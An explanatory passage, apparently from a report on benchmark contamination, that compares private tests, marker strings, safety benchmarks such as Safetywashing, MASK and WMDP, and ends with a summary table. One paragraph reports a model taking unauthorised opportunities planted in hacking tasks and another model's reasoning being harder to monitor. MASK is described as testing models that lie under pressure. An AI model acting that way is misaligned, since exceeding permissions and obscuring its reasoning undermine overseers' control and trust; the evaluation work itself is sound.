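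Partial release lets outsiders inspect some of the questions immediately. Epoch published 12 FrontierMath problems, and one of them contained a mistake. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but their answer didn't match the official one. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Sculley and colleagues discuss, publishes half of its test set and keeps the rest private. A model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it. But a public sample also shows developers what kind of tasks to write for training.

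Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so there were no answers to hide. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. The problems and code are public, and each attempt has a budget of $300. Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. When solutions appear, Epoch can compare models only on the problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

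This design preserves most of the reproducibility. It also gives developers public tasks with an automatic checker, which is most of a training environment, though a model that almost never succeeds would learn little from them. The scores measure more than mathematical insight, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. For another Erdős problem, formalizing an 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines of Lean.

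### Marker strings

The easiest precaution is to put a marker string, a long random code, in a benchmark's files with a request to keep those files out of training data. Developers can search for the code and remove any file that contains it from their training data. Outsiders can later ask a model to complete the code. If it succeeds, it has probably trained on at least one document that included the code.

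BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, used such a string, but OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that parts of the benchmark had accidentally ended up in the training data. The string helps only if developers look for it, and it is lost when somebody retypes or translates a question.

Marker strings don't make a test harder to reproduce, but developers can still use the test as a target, as feedback and in advertising. Sculley and colleagues go further and propose a common standard under which companies that offer models over the internet would avoid collecting or training on evaluation data.

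### Safety benchmarks that don't track general ability

Researchers can also measure something other than capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that safety researchers should prefer benchmarks on which models don't improve just by becoming more generally capable. Safetywashing is their word for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They first gave each of several dozen language models a single capability score, based on its results on many standard benchmarks:

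cᵢ = Σ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is how far model i scored above or below the average on benchmark j, in standard deviations. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, sets the weights wⱼ so that the combined score spreads the models out as widely as possible. This single score captured about three quarters of the variation in the models' results.

They then compared the models' order on each safety benchmark with their order on capability, using Spearman's rank correlation:

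ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on a safety test. The squared differences sum to 2, so ρ is 0.9, and the safety test adds little to what the capability score already shows. If the safety ranks were 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, ρ would be −0.3.

The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. For calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the correlation depended on the scoring rule. It was strong for the Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, and weak for a rule that measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

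Some of the same researchers later applied the idea in MASK (2025), a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy. It compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. This result supports the claim that researchers can measure some safety properties separately from capability, though it isn't an independent check of the original correlations.

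Critics can object that a useful safety property may improve with capability. A model that understands instructions better is less likely to delete the wrong files. Safety scores may also correlate with capability because the companies with the strongest models do the most safety training. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol took an unauthorised opportunity planted in hacking tasks 48.2 per cent of the time, and the more capable Astra never did. If other companies' models followed the same pattern, scores on the test would correlate strongly with capability, even if safety training had caused the improvement. But OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, so not every safety property improved.

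A low correlation doesn't make a test good, since a test scored by coin flips would have one too. The correlation also describes only existing models, so it can't show what will happen when developers start optimising for the test. Training models on human ratings began partly as safety research, and it made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell.

Benchmarks of this kind could steer competition towards safety without helping developers much with capabilities. But a government can't use them to find out whether a model has reached a dangerous level of skill, so they don't replace capability tests.

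### WMDP and proxy questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues published in 2024, measures a dangerous capability indirectly. It contains several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Publishing the most hazardous facts would have defeated the purpose, so the team asked about related knowledge and removed sensitive material. They assumed that a model that can answer questions about the related material is more likely to be able to answer questions about the dangerous parts too.

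Anyone can run the test and check the results. But a high score doesn't show that a model could help someone carry out an attack, which also takes practical skill and planning.

Developers also use WMDP to test methods for removing hazardous knowledge from models. They try to lower the WMDP score without reducing general ability, so competition on the benchmark can make models safer. Scores can be misleading here too, because other researchers have found that a little further training often restores knowledge that seemed to be gone. Someone could also use the public questions to raise a model's score, though the benchmark limits the harm by leaving out the most sensitive material.

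### The measures compared

The table shows how far each measure closes the four channels. "Open" means developers can use the benchmark in that way about as easily as an ordinary public one.

| Measure | Target | Feedback | Training tasks | Investment | Loss of reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private test, public scores | Open | Mostly closed, unless a developer has a copy | Closed for the questions, open for similar tasks | Open | High |
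| Third-party test, public scores | Open | Mostly closed if runs are few | Closed for the questions, open for similar tasks | Open | High for outsiders, though the third party can repeat its runs |
| Third-party test, scores only for a regulator | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Closed for the questions | Mostly closed | Nearly total |
| Competition with fresh questions | Open, and often stronger | Closed on the final questions | Closed until the questions are public | Open | Moderate, since nobody can repeat it on equal terms |
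| Delayed release | Open | Mostly closed until release | Closed until release | Open | High at first, then low |
| Partial release | Open | Open on the public part | Open on the public part | Open | Moderate |
| Public unsolved problems | Open | Weak while models rarely succeed | Open, but of little use while models rarely succeed | Open | Low |
| Marker strings | Open | Open | Partly closed if developers filter their data | Open | None |
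| Safety benchmark with a low capability correlation | Open, but directed at safety | Open, but mainly about safety | Open, but mainly for safety | Open | None if public |
| Public proxy questions | Open in either direction | Open | Open, without the most sensitive material | Open | Low |
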